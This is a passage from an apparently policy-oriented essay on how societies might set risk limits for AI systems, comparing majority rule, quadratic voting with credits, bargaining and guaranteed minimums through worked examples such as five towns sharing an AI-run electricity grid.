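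Participants liked all four versions, with average ratings on a five-point scale of 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal tokens, 4.17 for quadratic voting with unequal tokens, and 3.96 and 3.93 for the two weighted versions. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each made people more confident that the distribution of voting power would not lead to unexpected outcomes, and combining them had an especially large effect. People also rated the process higher for political equality when tokens were equal. The researchers asked about many aspects of the vote, so some of the differences may be due to chance, although the result for political equality was strong.

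Sharma and colleagues say that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their experiment cannot show this, because none of the four versions gave each person a single vote. They also did not identify a minority with strong preferences and check whether it got more of what it wanted. A better test would include an ordinary vote and a question on which a minority had much more at stake than the majority, with a separate measure of those stakes. A binding result would also help. Some participants doubted that their votes would change any model, and people with such doubts have little reason to think hard about how to spend their tokens.

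## Whether intensity should count in setting limits on AI

Suppose five towns share an electricity grid and want an AI system to run it. They must agree on a maximum yearly probability of a serious failure, such as a blackout lasting several days. A stricter limit means more testing and more expensive electricity. Three towns would accept 1 in 10,000. The other two, where many people depend on ventilators at home, want 1 in 10 million. Majority rule sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, the median of the five, because any proposal for a stricter limit loses by three to two.

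Now suppose each town's loss is the square of the distance between the exponent it wants and the one it gets, multiplied by the intensity of its preference. If that intensity is a for each permissive town and b for each cautious town, the total loss from a limit of 10^−x is 3a(x − 4)² + 2b(x − 7)². It is smallest when x = (12a + 14b)/(3a + 2b).

| Intensities | Limit with the smallest total loss |
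|---|---|
| All five towns care equally | 10^−5.2, about 1 in 160,000 |
| The cautious two care three times as much | 10^−6, or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The permissive three care three times as much | 10^−4.5, about 1 in 35,000 |

Intensity can therefore tighten a limit or loosen it. All three results are stricter than the majority's choice, but that is because the distances are squared, so the permissive towns lose almost nothing by making a small concession. The best limit also depends on the scale. If the towns measured distance in probabilities instead of exponents, the best limit with the cautious two caring three times as much would be about 1 in 30,000, because 10^−6 and 10^−7 are both practically zero on that scale.

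Not all the methods that this example might seem to favour give a limit of 10^−6. Under quadratic voting, with equal credits and no other question on the ballot, the permissive towns beat the cautious ones by 30 votes to 20, and the limit is again 10^−4. The Nash bargaining solution depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the fallback is a limit of 10^−2, the towns settle on about 10^−4.4, and if it is 10^−8, they settle on about 10^−6.6. Tripling any town's losses changes neither of these settlements.

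### People with the most to lose

The cautious towns have a good claim to extra weight, since a blackout would kill some of their residents but only inconvenience other people. Harm from AI may often be this uneven. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for dealing with the risks. The people who set limits on AI may therefore have less to lose than the people those limits affect.

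A minority may also need protection from a limit that is too strict. Suppose 990 people feel slightly uneasy about AI systems that describe strangers' faces, and ten blind people rely on these systems to get about. A ban benefits each of the 990 by 1 unit and harms each blind person by 200. Under majority rule the ban passes by 990 to 10, although it does about twice as much harm as good.

There is some evidence that developers overlook minorities of this kind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that some people dislike chatbots that act human or try to build a relationship with them. It argues that the majority's preferences outweigh those of this group when developers train on simple comparisons.

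Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a method that in effect picks a person at random and follows that person's wishes. They prove that it can lose nearly all the available welfare when a small group cares a great deal and an overwhelming majority mildly disagrees. But they did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. This is a reason not to assume that intense minorities are common. The result is weaker evidence about limits on dangerous systems, because someone deciding which stranger gets a kidney has little at stake.

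Levine and colleagues argue that a bargain that leaves everyone better off than their best alternative avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the rest. They think actual negotiation between people is particularly important in new situations where many parties need a definite answer. Limits on AI fit that description. But a town with no good alternative would also consent to a bad limit.

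### Strong feelings and beliefs about risk

A town may push hard for a strict limit on an AI system because it has more to lose or because it thinks the system is more dangerous, and its votes would look the same in either case.

Suppose five people vote on a safety test that would add $50 a year to each person's electricity bill. They agree that the test would prevent a failure costing each of them $1 million. Four of them put the yearly chance of a failure at 1 in 100,000, so the test is worth only $10 a year to each. The fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, so the test is worth $1,000 a year to her. She expects to gain $950 overall, while the others expect to lose $40 each. If the group adds up intensities, the test goes ahead, but her preference is stronger only because she thinks a failure is a hundred times more likely.

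That might be the right result. Adding up what the test is worth to each person is equivalent to averaging their estimates, which is sensible if each person is equally likely to be right. The average is about 1 in 4,800. If the fifth person is right, the test saves the group an average of $4,750 a year after its cost, and if the other four are right, it wastes only $200. But one high estimate can dominate an ordinary average. The median estimate is 1 in 100,000 and the geometric average is about 1 in 40,000, and by either one the test costs more than it is worth. Adding up intensities therefore commits the group to one way of combining estimates, and it gives people more influence the more they overestimate a risk, whereas under majority rule even a huge error affects only one vote.

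Public arguments about AI seem to be largely about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and compared optimists with pessimists. They looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. On the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 40.1 per cent of these were about causes and effects, 25.7 per cent were about forecasts, and only 11.1 per cent were about values. The guests are not a sample of the public, and the count doesn't show which disagreements matter most to them. Still, it suggests that a vote weighted by intensity would often give weight to forecasts.

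Those forecasts vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Koçak and colleagues found that both men treat extinction as unacceptable. People who seek out the subject may also give different forecasts from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50 per cent among the audience before a Harvard event, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Such an audience would probably spend far more credits on AI than other voters, whether or not its estimate was better.

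Differences in belief can even make people agree on something that is bad for all of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls this "spurious unanimity". Suppose two AI companies are deciding whether to support a licensing exam that only one of them will pass. The company that passes will take business worth 3 from the other, and the exam costs each company 1. If both are 90 per cent sure of passing, each expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 − 1, or 1.4. Their intensities add up to 2.8 in favour, but whichever company passes, their combined loss will be 2. Bargaining would not prevent this, because both companies would willingly agree to the exam.

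One remedy is to separate the two questions, with a panel estimating how likely each failure is under each possible limit and the public saying how much it would give up to avoid that failure. Economic theory gives this some support. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites Mongin's 1995 result that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship can always respect unanimous preferences between uncertain prospects and also maximise expected utility. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring the group to follow its members only where their beliefs agree, and by combining beliefs separately from utilities. How much weight to give each person's utility remains an ethical choice.

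Choosing the panel would be contentious. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, or perhaps people study AI safety because they are already worried. A government that picked its panel from either group would largely determine the limit. It could at least publish the range of estimates and the limit each would support.

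Separating the questions helps less where people disagree about what is valuable. Koçak and colleagues found that values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, though they had too few examples to be sure. The intensity of people's preferences about companions is also hard to interpret. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences mix people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and leave out their reasons. If a lonely man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day puts all his credits into defeating a limit on such chatbots, his ballot can't show whether the chatbot has helped him or he has become addicted to it. Edelman and colleagues want institutions to record what people value and why, but they concede that methods for doing this are still mostly theoretical.

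### Companies with concentrated interests

An AI company may care more about a limit than almost anyone else, and it is already organised. Suppose a limit would cost one company $10 billion and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people, or $15 billion in total. Under quadratic voting with dollars, the public would win by 3 to 2 if everyone acted alone. But if the company paid 1,000 employees to buy votes on its behalf, it could get 1,000 times as many votes and win by 10,000 to 15. This roughly assumes that the chance of one more vote changing the result stayed the same.

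Equal credits remove most of this advantage. The 1,000 employees could cast at most 10,000 votes in total, while 300 million people who each spent one credit would cast 300 million. This is a strong reason to prefer credits to dollars for any decision that affects a large company.

Credits would not stop companies from trying to persuade voters or choose the people who write the ballot. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were spending money on the 2026 American elections to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million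 for or against one congressional candidate in New York.

Money did not reliably buy results. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost. Those candidates may have lost for other reasons, but the result fits Sledge's account of a public that had turned against the industry. Equal votes let many mildly hostile people resist a few intensely interested companies. Reformers who want to count intensity should be careful not to weaken that protection.

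Companies may have more power when nobody votes at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 per cent for its process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level was acceptable. In bargaining, a company that may release its system if talks fail has little reason to accept a strict limit. A law that forbids release without an agreed limit would shift the advantage to those who want a strict one, much as changing the fallback moved the five towns' limit from 10^−4.4 to 10^−6.6.

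### A single momentous decision

The cautious towns lost the vote with equal credits because the limit was the only question on the ballot. If there were ten questions, and the two cautious towns put all their credits on the limit while the three permissive towns spread theirs evenly, the cautious towns would win by 20 votes to 9.5.

This is the situation that worried Dahl, and credits handle it well, but only because the majority also wants to spend its credits on other issues. The more important a decision seems to everyone, the more closely voting with credits resembles majority rule. If all five towns think the limit matters far more than everything else, they all put nearly all their credits on it and the permissive towns win again.

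Saving credits for later votes would not help much if the decision might be irreversible. Someone who thinks a loose limit on AI could kill her has no reason to give way now in exchange for more influence next year. Legislators can trade votes across years because they expect to meet again, and the risk of a catastrophe might remove that expectation.

A better approach may be to split the decision into parts. The permissive towns want cheap electricity and the cautious ones want to keep ventilators running, so the permissive towns could pay for backup batteries in return for a looser limit. Both sides might prefer this to any single number between 10^−4 and 10^−7. Bargaining is better suited than voting to finding such a deal because the parties can propose options that were not on the ballot. It works less well when the harm would reach everyone and no backup exists.

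### False participants and missing ones

AI agents could make it easier to fake a large number of intense supporters. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes how automated responses distorted the British government's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Four out of five valid respondents supported the restrictions, so the fraud had reversed the apparent balance of opinion.

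A fraudster could have swung a vote with credits more easily than one with a single vote per person. If all 27,921 valid respondents had voted on the restrictions, supporters would have led by about 16,750 people. Under one person, one vote, a fraudster would have needed that many false accounts to tie. On a ballot of ten questions with 100 credits each, real people who spread their credits evenly would cast 3.2 votes each on vapes, while a false account could spend all its credits there and cast 10, so about 5,300 accounts would be enough. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway phone numbers for verifying accounts typically cost less than 30 US cents. At 30 cents each, numbers for 5,300 accounts would cost about $1,600.

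Agents can also operate those accounts and make them look different. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that quadratic voting's vulnerability to false identities becomes acute when agents can open accounts cheaply.

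The best defence is to choose the participants instead of letting them sign up. A government could draw names at random from a register, check each person's identity, and give everyone the same number of credits. A random sample would also include people who would never attend an event about AI. But identity checks can't stop a flood of artificial opinion from influencing real voters. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of cooperating agents that imitate human social behaviour to manipulate beliefs. A participant who met thousands of apparently angry neighbours online might spend her credits differently.

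Even a perfect sample of voters leaves out many of the people a limit affects. A system that one country permits may harm people in others, and people not yet born will live with the results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that others may have to represent small children and animals, because their preferences are hard to find out. Representatives could receive credits to spend on behalf of those who cannot vote, but they would have to guess the strength of preferences that nobody can report. They might also use the extra votes for themselves, as slaveholding states did under the Three-Fifths Compromise. A limit that no vote can remove may better protect those who cannot take part.

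### Minimum protections

Carol needed a right to practise her religion because adding up intensities would have let Ann and Bob stop her. A small religion might need similar protection if a majority passionately wanted the police to use AI to identify its members. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about how AI should behave but not the final standard, partly because majority values can impose serious burdens on minorities. Similarly, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that when developers add several goals into one score in training, high usefulness can make up for a severe violation of safety or privacy. They want developers to apply hard constraints first and optimise only among the options that remain.

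A community could set such minimums and use intensity to decide the rest. Suppose the five towns rule out any limit looser than 10^−5. When the cautious towns care three times as much, the result is still 10^−6. When the permissive towns care three times as much, the minimum keeps the limit at 10^−5 instead of letting it loosen to 10^−4.5. The total loss is about 15 per cent higher at 10^−5 than at 10^−4.5, which would be a reason to loosen the limit if nobody had a right to the protection.

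Wojtowicz and colleagues work out a general version, which maximises total welfare while keeping each person above a chosen minimum. In effect, it gives anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum enough extra weight to reach it. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare without a minimum left some people worse off than choosing answers at random would have. With a minimum, nobody fell below it, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences meant a large loss of welfare for others.

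A guaranteed minimum should protect particular interests, not preferences in general. If two people disagree about everything, the only way to leave neither worse off than they would be under a random choice is to choose at random. A guarantee that covered every preference would let one determined person block nearly any decision. A guarantee of life-saving electricity or freedom of worship would give that person much less power over other people's choices.

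Protection against risk also can't be absolute, because every useful system has some chance of failing. Someone has to choose an acceptable chance, such as 10^−5, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates power in whoever sets the minimums. The towns could set theirs by equal votes at a separate meeting, before they know which system they will buy, and require more than a simple majority to loosen it later. The cautious towns might still lose that first vote, and the method would then not guarantee the protection their ventilators need.
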